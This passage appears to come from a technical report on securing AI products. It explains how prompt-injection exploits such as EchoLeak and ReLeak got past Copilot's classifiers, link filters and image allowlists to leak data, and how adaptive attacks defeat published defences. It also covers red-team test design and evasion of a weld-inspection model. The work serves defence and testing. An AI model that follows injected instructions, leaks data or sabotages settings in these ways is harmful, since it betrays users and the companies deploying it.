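An attacker can commit sabotage if the assistant reads outside text and has the power to act. An injected instruction could make the assistant delete a file or change a tolerance in an order without sending anything out. Even if the assistant has no tools, the instruction could make it give the clerk a false summary.

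### EchoLeak and its successors

A maker can easily overlook a way for data to leave its product. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a vulnerability, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read a user's e-mail and files but could not send e-mail on its own. The researchers showed that an attacker could still extract data by sending one crafted e-mail.

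Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past safeguards in Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but it missed these because the e-mail read like a request to its human recipient. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The attackers used that format to put an image in the answer whose web address contained the stolen data. Copilot's window loaded images automatically, so the user didn't have to click on anything.

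The third safeguard let the browser load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. This service passed the data to the attacker. The e-mail also kept Copilot from citing it, so the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no real attacks that exploited the flaw. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Ravia (2025) warned in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that other assistants that draw on retrieved documents might have the same problem.

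Researchers have since found several similar vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability and product | What the victim had to do | What an attacker could get | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | E-mails and files the user could open | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Run a research task with Gmail connected | Data from the inbox | August 2025 |
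| Reprompt, personal version of Copilot | Click a link | Name, location and details from past chats | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | E-mails, login codes, meeting details and files | By June 2026 |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian's Rovo assistant | Click a link | Company data that Rovo could reach | By August 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | Confidential data from e-mails | September and November 2026 |

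The security firm Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and RovoBlast. In SearchLeak, the malicious link led to Microsoft's own website, so ordinary phishing protection did not block it (Taler, 2026). Copilot's safeguard turned any web code in an answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already loaded the image that carried the data. The request for that image went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, another approved address, which forwarded it to the attacker.

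The ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot came to light in December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three separate ways to steal data with a malicious e-mail. The victim did not have to open the e-mail, because Copilot could come across it while answering a legitimate request (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026). The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or program code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The attack using program code worked even though Microsoft's documentation stated that Copilot's isolated environment for running code blocked outgoing traffic.

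*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot vulnerability, from February 2024, in which an e-mail made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide them in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. Each fix closed one route, but researchers later found another, often by again putting data in a web address. Customers should therefore not take a patch as evidence that the assistant can now read strangers' e-mail safely.

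Those who found EchoLeak and ReLeak, or the vendors of the affected products, knew of no real attacks using these flaws. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports the same for SearchLeak at the time of disclosure, and there is no evidence that ShadowLeak was used in a campaign against victims. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed. ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer could not have found any trace of the theft in its own network records.

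### What tools and autonomy add

If an injection affects only a chatbot's answer, a person can still notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent, however, may cause harm before anyone checks its work. Each web page or result the agent reads gives an attacker another opportunity to inject instructions.

One example is RovoBlast, a vulnerability in Atlassian's AI assistant Rovo, which works across the company's project software and third-party services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Rovo included a research agent that could browse any website. After one click, this agent could find internal documents, rewrite them and post them on the public web in a single run. The records of such a run resembled those of ordinary research. Atlassian has fixed the vulnerability, but customers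 cannot remove Rovo completely and can only limit what it can access.

An agent with a memory can carry an injection into later conversations. CoSnitch, another Copilot vulnerability, combined malicious links with instructions planted in Copilot's persistent memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft has patched the vulnerability on its servers. A maker that finds an injection in such a product has to clear the memory as well as delete the document or link that delivered the instructions.

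Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, reports that "excessive agency", the risk from giving a system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list. In a factory, an assistant that only explains rejected welds can mislead a worker, but if the assistant can also change the station's rejection threshold, a malicious instruction in a supplier's data sheet could make it loosen the threshold and let cracked parts through.

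### How well the defences work

Model developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions until it mostly ignores them. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with 123 attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added protections and 11.2% afterwards. In November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with better safeguards, but said this was still a meaningful risk.

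A low rate gives limited comfort because an attacker can try again. If each malicious e-mail had a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n e-mails succeeds would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious e-mail has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one e-mail will probably resist a near-copy, but an attacker can also learn from failures.

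Newer models are also vulnerable. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its test built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company says no other known test has had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the best training now defeats most published tests, though PromptArmor sells security and therefore has an interest in finding weaknesses.

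Training can also make an assistant less useful by causing it to ignore instructions that the user wanted it to follow, such as those in a manual. A manufacturer that buys its model can measure this effect using its own documents but can do little to change it.

#### Filters before and after the model

An input filter checks text for injected instructions before the text reaches the model. In AgentDojo, a 2024 test from researchers at ETH Zurich, an agent carries out tasks such as handling e-mail and bank payments while attackers plant instructions in the data. One filter cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from roughly half to about 8%. But the filter also removed harmless text, so the agent completed only 41% of its ordinary tasks, down from 69%, a loss that a manufacturer would be unlikely to accept in a commercial product.

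Even the 8% may be too optimistic, because it comes from a fixed set of attacks. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

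Output filters check the model's output and can remove links, images and anything that looks like a password, however the injection is worded. SearchLeak shows that a filter must act before the browser displays any part of the answer. Taler also recommends reviewing the list of approved addresses for any service that fetches pages on request. The user loses some links and pictures, but this matters little for an assistant that mainly explains rejected welds.

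#### Fewer rights and human approval

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. AgentDojo tested a version in which the agent chose its tools from the user's request before reading any outside text. Attacks succeeded only about 7% of the time, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than without the defence. It fails when the task and the attack need the same tools. For example, a clerk who asks the assistant to answer an e-mail has to let it send e-mail, and an injected instruction could use that access too.

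Access to data matters as much as access to tools. Mascellino reports that Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services from Rovo and keeping legal, personnel and financial documents out of its reach. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside senders' text separate from internal documents, which would have blocked EchoLeak but makes answers less complete. They give no test results, so a company would have to check for itself how much the answers leave out.

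Human confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the system carries it out. It works best for rare actions with clear consequences, such as sending a file to a new address. It does not prevent a leak through an image that loads automatically, because no one is asked to approve the loading. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps a day will also stop reading the requests closely.

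Restricting an agent's access can reduce that burden. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to certain folders and network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many malicious requests people would catch.

#### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stronger approach is to decide on the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published such a design, called CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send a customer the latest price list, using the address in the customer's last e-mail.

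1. One model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that finds the e-mail, extracts the address and sends the price list there.
2. A second model reads the e-mail and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions in the e-mail cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the price list, it checks the company's rules, for example that price lists may go only to known customers.

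An attacker could still put a false address in the e-mail. The second model might return it, but the rule would stop the message unless the address belonged to another known customer. The rule is enforced by ordinary software, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without it. That is a much smaller loss than the input filter caused, but the guarantee depends on rules that someone has to write and maintain. It also covers only the assistant's actions, not the accuracy of what it writes, so a malicious e-mail can still produce a misleading summary. CaMeL is poorly suited to open-ended requests, such as "deal with whatever this customer wants", because the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the e-mail.

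A maker can often apply the same idea more simply. The assistant at the weld station can explain a rejection without being able to change settings, access the internet or display outside images. An office assistant that has to read strangers' mail, search company files and send replies needs a separation like CaMeL's, or a person who approves every message that leaves the company.

### What counts as a "model flaw"

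Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model itself that could be called a "model flaw", a term that Article 15(5) of the AI Act leaves undefined. The term could cover every defect in a model, including ordinary mistakes, or only weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

The narrower reading fits the law better, because Article 15(5) is about outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, while other paragraphs of the article deal with accuracy and with resilience to errors and faults. The CEN-CENELEC draft also supports this reading. Its introduction lists "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats, and its chapter on testing has a clause called "Model or algorithm exploitation testing". In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues similarly leave out failures, such as inaccuracy, that occur without an attacker.

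Overall accuracy can hide a serious flaw. Take the weld model that learned by accident, from one careful supplier's parts, that a stamp means a sound weld. Suppose the maker tests it on 1,000 cracked welds, of which only 10 have a stamp:

| | Cracked welds in the test | Wrongly passed | Share wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a stamp | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Without a stamp | 990 | 11 | 1.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

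An error rate of 2% may be acceptable for this product. But a dishonest supplier who notices the pattern in the model's mistakes can stamp every cracked weld and get about 90% of them through. A model with the same error rate, whose mistakes follow no pattern that anyone can find, would be much harder to exploit.

This could count as evasion, because the draft defines model evasion broadly, as an attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. It is not data poisoning, because nobody tampered with the training data. Separating the attack (the supplier's stamp) from the flaw (the shortcut that makes it work) helps in choosing a repair. Training the model to resist tiny pixel changes would not remove the shortcut, but adding photographs of stamped, cracked welds to the training data might.

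Some cases are harder to classify. A programming assistant may invent the name of a software package, which at first is only an error. If the model keeps inventing the same name, the error becomes predictable enough to exploit. Without altering the model, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

EchoLeak involved weaknesses of both kinds. The model followed instructions from an outsider, which is arguably a model flaw, although the draft covers generative models in a separate clause. The link filter also missed one way of writing a link, which was an ordinary software bug that programmers could fix without retraining anything.

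Whether a failure is a security problem can also depend on the circumstances. If low afternoon sun makes the weld camera miss cracks, the maker has an accuracy or robustness problem. If a supplier learns of this and starts delivering its worst parts at that time of day, the maker also has a security problem. A maker can prepare by asking, for each failure it already knows about, whether an outsider could cause it on purpose and who would gain.

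## Testing a product against attack

To find out whether an outsider could deliberately make its product fail, a maker can have someone try. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't show this. When Google set rules for unlocking phones by face or fingerprint, its engineers explained on the Android Developers Blog (2018) that the usual error rates are based on random inputs and don't account for an active attacker.

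The same gap exists in weld inspection. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes a system that classifies photographs of welds as sound, defective or "unknown", with an operator reviewing all but those classified as sound. The French research programme Confiance.ai ran a public contest on this task. Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which contains the contest's rules, tests whether a model copes with blur, changes in brightness, rotation and shifted parts, all of which can occur by accident on a production line. The protocol does not test deliberate attacks, so a model could get full marks and still classify a cracked weld as sound because someone has marked it with a pen.

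### Planning the test

Suppose the maker of the weld station wants to test it against the subcontractor described earlier, who marks the metal so that bad welds pass. The maker should settle the following points before the attacks begin, because it may be tempted to redefine success once it has the results.

| Decision | Choice for this test |
|---|---|
| What to protect | The rejection of cracked welds |
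| Attacker's access | The metal surface and the station's verdicts, but not its confidence scores |
| Attacker's knowledge | The public base model and the way any defence works |
| Attacker's budget | 500 photographs and two working days per attempt |
| Success | A cracked weld that the station rejects when unmarked passes when marked |
| Comparison | The same weld with an arbitrary mark, and sound welds with and without marks |
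| Highest acceptable success rate | 1%, shown with 95% confidence |

An "unknown" verdict sends the part to an inspector, so it does not count as a success for this attacker. But someone who could turn most verdicts into "unknown" could stop the line, so the maker should count "unknown" verdicts separately. The arbitrary marks serve as a control. If any scribble gets a cracked weld through, the station is fragile and exploiting it takes no skill.

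Testing on the sound welds shows how much a defence impairs normal use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations of agents do not measure this. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, which would make it impractical.

Testers can develop marks on digital images, but they should test them on real metal in front of the real camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against 30 printed patterns at different distances, angles and light levels. One defence that had done well on digital images did worse than many others through a real camera, because it often mistook people for attack patterns.

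The testers also need the version of the model that will ship. Makers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it can run on a small computer. Vassilev and colleagues report that compression can make a model less resistant to attack, and that an attacker can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once compressed.

### Counting successes

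The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. An evasion test should include only cracked welds that the station rejects when there is no attack. Otherwise, the station's ordinary mistakes would be counted as successful attacks.

The success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one method of getting around a chatbot's restrictions scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had one. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two scores are little evidence of which method is better.

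They also sent plain harmful requests, with no attack method, to an older chatbot 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try each, although it used a different judge.

The judge is whoever, or whatever, decides if an attempt succeeded. At the weld station this is easy, because the testers know which welds are cracked. For an assistant's free text, testers often use another language model, which makes mistakes of its own:

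measured rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

Suppose half of the attacks on a product actually succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but mislabels 30% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with the same overall accuracy could produce a measured rate of 46% for a second product with the same true rate. A maker should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each product it compares.

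### What a clean result proves

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5% risk that a clean result was luck, so they look for the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Any higher success rate would probably have shown up in the test. After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%.

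| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 real attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A station that has withstood 300 attempts could therefore still, quite plausibly, let a persistent subcontractor through.

If some attempts succeed, the measured success rate may be too high or too low. With 12 successes in 300 attempts, the measured rate is 4%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 7%. A rival product with 18 successes out of 300 might therefore be no worse.

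A clean result also means little if the attack was too weak to break anything. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a testing campaign breaks 90% of unsafe products but only 10% of safe ones, a single clean result cuts the odds that a product is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If an unsafe product failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a fixed set of test prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. The maker can check the strength of its attack by first running it on a station with the defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the finished product is not evidence that the defences work.

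### When attempts are not independent

The formula requires independent attempts, and a weld station offers few. The data set in Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* has 22,851 photographs, but only 500 show a defective weld. If a fifth of the photographs are set aside for testing, as in the contest's protocol, the maker has about 100 photographs of defective welds to attack. Even if every attack fails, the attacks' true success rate could be 3%.

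Photographing each weld several times does not solve this. Suppose the testers take 15 pictures each of 20 cracked welds and all 300 attacks fail. If pictures of the same weld always get the same verdict, the test really contains 20 attempts, and the true rate could be 14%. For cases in between, statisticians use the correlation r between results from the same weld. With m pictures per weld, n pictures are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

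n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 300 pictures are worth about 38, and the upper limit is nearly 8%.

Some targets are also much harder to attack than others, which makes repeated attempts less productive than the simple formula predicts. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes trying to hijack an agent with five kinds of injected task. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 tries raised this to 80%. If each independent try had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded on all of them. Success rates must therefore have differed widely between tasks. Some tasks, such as running a malicious program, would also do far more damage than others.

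An attacker who learns from each failure also breaks the assumption, because the fiftieth try is more likely to succeed than the first. The tester can solve this by counting the whole campaign as one attempt. In the test planned above, each attempt starts afresh, uses up to 500 photographs and counts as a single success or failure.

Stations in different factories aren't independent either if they run the same parameter file. A mark that works on one will probably work on all of them.

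### Why fixed attacks overstate security

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a published list of attacks against it. But the developers of the defence have usually seen the list, or attacks much like it, and may have tuned their product to stop them. A real attacker can study the defence and try an attack that is not on the list.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of the 12 published defences they evaluated and used plenty of computing power. As mentioned earlier, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

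Two of the defences change only the wording around untrusted text. In AgentDojo, the agent test introduced earlier, fixed attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. One defence relies on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Attacks got past it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

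Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, but they warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed between defences. They also set out to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A maker needs to know both, because some attackers, such as a subcontractor with a pen, will not rent a computing cluster. Testers should therefore record the queries, hours and money each successful attack took.

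A weaker attacker with fewer resources still does much better than a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites its attacks automatically, learning only whether each one worked, and tests it against ten defences and five models. On one small model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, which used a stronger attacker and a different set-up, the same filter let through 71%.

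Some defences withstood *AutoDojo*, especially those that limit what an agent can do. Five defences had seemed strong on that small model, but adapting the attack made little difference only against Progent, which restricts the agent's use of tools. Attacks worked much better when the user let a document determine what the agent should do. A test of the maintenance assistant should therefore include the kind of vague requests workers really make, such as "do what this supplier notice asks".

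Even an adaptive test can make a product look safer than it is if the attacks were tuned to a different product. *RATION* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, tuned its attacks to its own system and then replayed them against others. The paper acknowledges that this may understate how vulnerable the other systems are. A maker choosing between two suppliers should have the testers tune their attacks to each product separately.

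Only seven of the 22 studies of agent security reviewed in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) report a concrete evaluation of a defence, whether adaptive or not.

### Benchmarks, tools, people and proofs

Makers can choose among four kinds of test, which differ mainly in the range of attacks they cover.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed public test) | Low | Known attacks | High |
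| Automated tool | Low to moderate | Variations that the tool can generate | High, if testers record versions and settings |
| Human red team (people hired to attack the product) | High | New ideas, including attacks that combine several weaknesses | Low |
| Formal guarantee | High, mostly for computing and specialists | Every input within a stated limit, and none beyond it | High |

Benchmarks make products easy to compare only if everyone uses the same one in the same way. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers make different assumptions. They list AgentDojo among the public benchmarks, and Garak and PyRIT among the free tools that help developers look for weaknesses.

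The French research institute CEA-List has built a tool for industrial models, called AIMOS, which checks whether a model's answers stay stable when its inputs change. The institute tried it on increasingly blurred weld images from Renault and on 45 Airbus networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. Of these networks, 42 were more than 95% stable and the other three were only 60 to 70% stable. The results are reproducible, and Renault planned to use the tool in its quality control. However, AIMOS applies changes chosen in advance rather than searching for the worst one as an attacker would.

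People are still good at finding attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because a success by any one participant counted, so a maker that hires two testers for a week should expect less. In a later contest, which CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

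Automated attacks may be catching up with human testers. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that autonomously research attacks, and presents this as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

Formal guarantees, such as the one from randomised smoothing, are the only results here that cover untried attacks, and they hold only within their stated limits. Vassilev and colleagues report that formal methods are rare even in aviation and cryptography because of their high cost, and that companies in those fields use them mainly because regulations require it.

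For the weld station, the maker could sensibly run automated tests on every update and bring in a human red team before the first sale and after major changes. The maker can add every attack that the red team discovers to the automated tests, which then cover those attacks in every later update at little extra cost.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

No test can show that a product is secure enough until someone decides how much failure is acceptable. The NIST catalogue deliberately makes no recommendation on this, because the answer depends on how the product is used. The testing requirements in the CEN-CENELEC draft include a clause on acceptance criteria.

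Phone makers have had such thresholds for years. In 2018, Google began classing a phone's face or fingerprint check as strong only if at most 7% of attempts to fool it succeeded. Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* reports that a weak check could still unlock the phone but could not approve payments. The test was therefore stricter where a failure would do more harm. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login methods, lists limits of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023). The exact figures are harder to justify, and critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* argued that the limit for a strong check should be closer to 1%.

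A maker could derive its own threshold from the harm that a successful attack would cause:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerable loss per year / (expected attacks per year × loss per success)

The Confiance.ai protocol assigns a cost to each kind of verdict. Passing a defective weld costs 3,000 units and rejecting a sound one costs 30. If the factory could tolerate a loss of 6,000 units a year and expected 200 attacks, the highest acceptable success rate for attacks would be 6,000 / (200 × 3,000), or 1%. Showing that a product meets this limit takes about 300 independent test attacks, all of which fail.

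If a failed weld could injure someone, the loss might be 1,000 times greater. The acceptable rate would fall to 0.001%, and the test would need about 300,000 clean attempts, far more than the supply of cracked welds allows. Kaur calculates that for any rate below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean results are weak evidence, because they shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. No such test can show that a product meets Renault's requirement that a defective weld must never pass. In these cases the maker has to reduce the harm by other means, such as adding a second sensor or having an inspector check every safety-critical seam.

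A manufacturer can use the same costs to decide whether a defence is worth having. Suppose a defence lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 10% but makes the station reject an extra 1% of sound welds. Under the protocol's costs, which include 26.4 units for catching a defective weld and 0.4 for passing a sound one, the defence saves about 890 units per attack and adds about 300 units per 1,000 sound welds. It is therefore worth having only if the station faces at least one attack per 3,000 or so sound welds.

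The weak point in both calculations is the number of attacks, which nobody knows in advance and which can jump once a successful method becomes public. The maker should try several values for this number and see whether the decision changes.

### Why each attack needs its own result

A single robustness score would be convenient for buyers, but the attack categories don't share a unit of measurement.

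| Attack | One attempt in a test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A training run with planted bad examples | Share of runs in which the checks miss them and the attack works |
| Model poisoning | A base model with a planted backdoor | Share of such models that get through the maker's checks |
| Evasion | A campaign to get one cracked weld passed | Share of campaigns that succeed |
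| Membership inference | A guess about one record | Members found at a very low false-positive rate |
| Model copying | A campaign with a fixed number of queries | How often the copy agrees with the original |
| Prompt injection | A task with a planted instruction | Share of tasks in which the assistant carries it out |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, and a good result in one row could hide a disastrous one in another. In the contest's overall score, for example, robustness to blur and similar disturbances has a weight of 25%, so a model with no such robustness could still score 75 out of 100 if it were perfect in every other respect.

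A maker should therefore set a threshold for each attack that matters to its product and require the product to meet all of them.

### The verdict, and the next test

Suppose the testers run one campaign against each of 100 cracked welds, and the acceptable success rate for attacks is 1%. If four campaigns succeed, the station fails, because the true rate is very likely above 1%. If none succeeds, the station still does not pass, because the true rate could be as high as 3%. The maker can then test more welds, including some that the factory cracks on purpose, although these may differ from natural ones. It can also add a second check and rely on both checks to justify selling the station.

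After a failure, the maker might retrain the model on photographs of the marks that fooled it. Testing it again with the same marks and welds would show only that it had learned those examples. The new test needs different welds and attackers who know about the repair. CAISI followed the same principle when it developed attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against a model that older attacks had beaten only 11% of the time.

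A test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. A new parameter file, base model, camera or lamp can change the result, and so can a newly published attack, even if the station has not changed. Most makers could not afford to repeat the full test every time, but they can rerun their stored attacks overnight. If a mark that failed to fool the old version gets a cracked weld past the new one, the maker should hold back the update and call in the red team.

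## How ready companies are, and how readiness is measured

A company's preparedness is how far it can prevent, detect, respond to and recover from attacks on its AI components. Much of this depends on things a product test doesn't show, such as whether the company would notice a real attack, know which factories run the affected model, and have a clean copy to restore. Researchers, governments and security firms have looked for evidence of preparedness in four places.

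| Evidence | Typical question | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answers | Have you heard of data poisoning? | Whether people know what to look for | Whether anyone acts on that knowledge |
| Safeguards | Does your incident plan cover AI? | Whether a safeguard exists | Whether it works |
| Tests and exercises | How long did it take to restore the model? | How a system or a team coped with one scenario | How they would cope with another, or without warning |
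| Incident records | Which attacks have happened? | That an attack works outside the laboratory | How common it is |

The maker of the weld station could do well on most of these measures and still be unprepared. Its engineers might be able to explain every attack, and it might have a written incident plan and no recorded incidents, but still need three weeks to find out which parameter file each customer is running.

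### What practitioners know and report

For one of the earliest studies, Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, mostly in the United States or Europe. They spoke to a developer and someone responsible for security at each one, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed the popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against such attacks.

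These organisations had fairly mature machine-learning projects, and 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, so they were probably better prepared than the average factory. But the interviews are more than six years old and predate the AI assistants that many companies now use.

Some people who build models didn't know the common attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had heard of none of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, such as evasion and poisoning.

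Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 69% worked for organisations in the United States or Europe. The researchers asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems and, if so, what the most severe case was. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes.

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
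|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Only five respondents, or 3.6%, described an attack on machine learning. Two of the evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Excluding those two cases, about 2% of respondents described an attack. In one of the poisoning cases, employees of a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling, much like the example of the labelling contractor at the weld station.

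The researchers also asked about a made-up attack, in which training data would delete an untrained model. Respondents were much less concerned about it than about the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern, so these ratings deserve some caution. The 40 respondents who had studied attacks on machine learning reported an average of 3.5 kinds of safeguard out of seven, compared with 2.7 for the rest. Knowledge may lead to better protection, but it may also be that companies with more safeguards train their staff, or that trained staff are better at listing what their company has.

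For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders can access in their AI systems. About 77% worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. Outsiders could query the model in 39.5% of cases and see its outputs in 49.1%, but could access the training data in only 6.6%. Of the respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, which exposes them to model poisoning.

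Academic attacks often assumed more access than survey respondents' systems allowed. In most of the poisoning papers compared with the survey, the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit.

These figures describe companies' exposure to attack. A company whose model anyone can query has more to prepare for, but it may have prepared well. The researchers found no link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access their companies gave to their models. They suggest that access may depend instead on the business model, the application or the industry.

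The researchers also asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, which is a much closer measure of preparedness. The answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, centred on 50, and their distribution provided too little information, so the researchers left the question out of their analysis.

The newer *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) doesn't fill the gap. It surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni platform. Five of them had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine-learning background made no clear difference.

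In the academic part of the study, the researchers gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two hacking exercises, one of which involved poisoning a bakery chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security. This result is useful for anyone planning a training course, but the study does not measure European industry's readiness, and the researchers call the evidence from the professionals exploratory.

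### How much a small survey can show

Suppose that seven of 139 respondents had reported an attack on their AI systems, which is 5.0%. If the respondents were a random sample, a true rate p would be consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, as long as:

|7/139 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/139)

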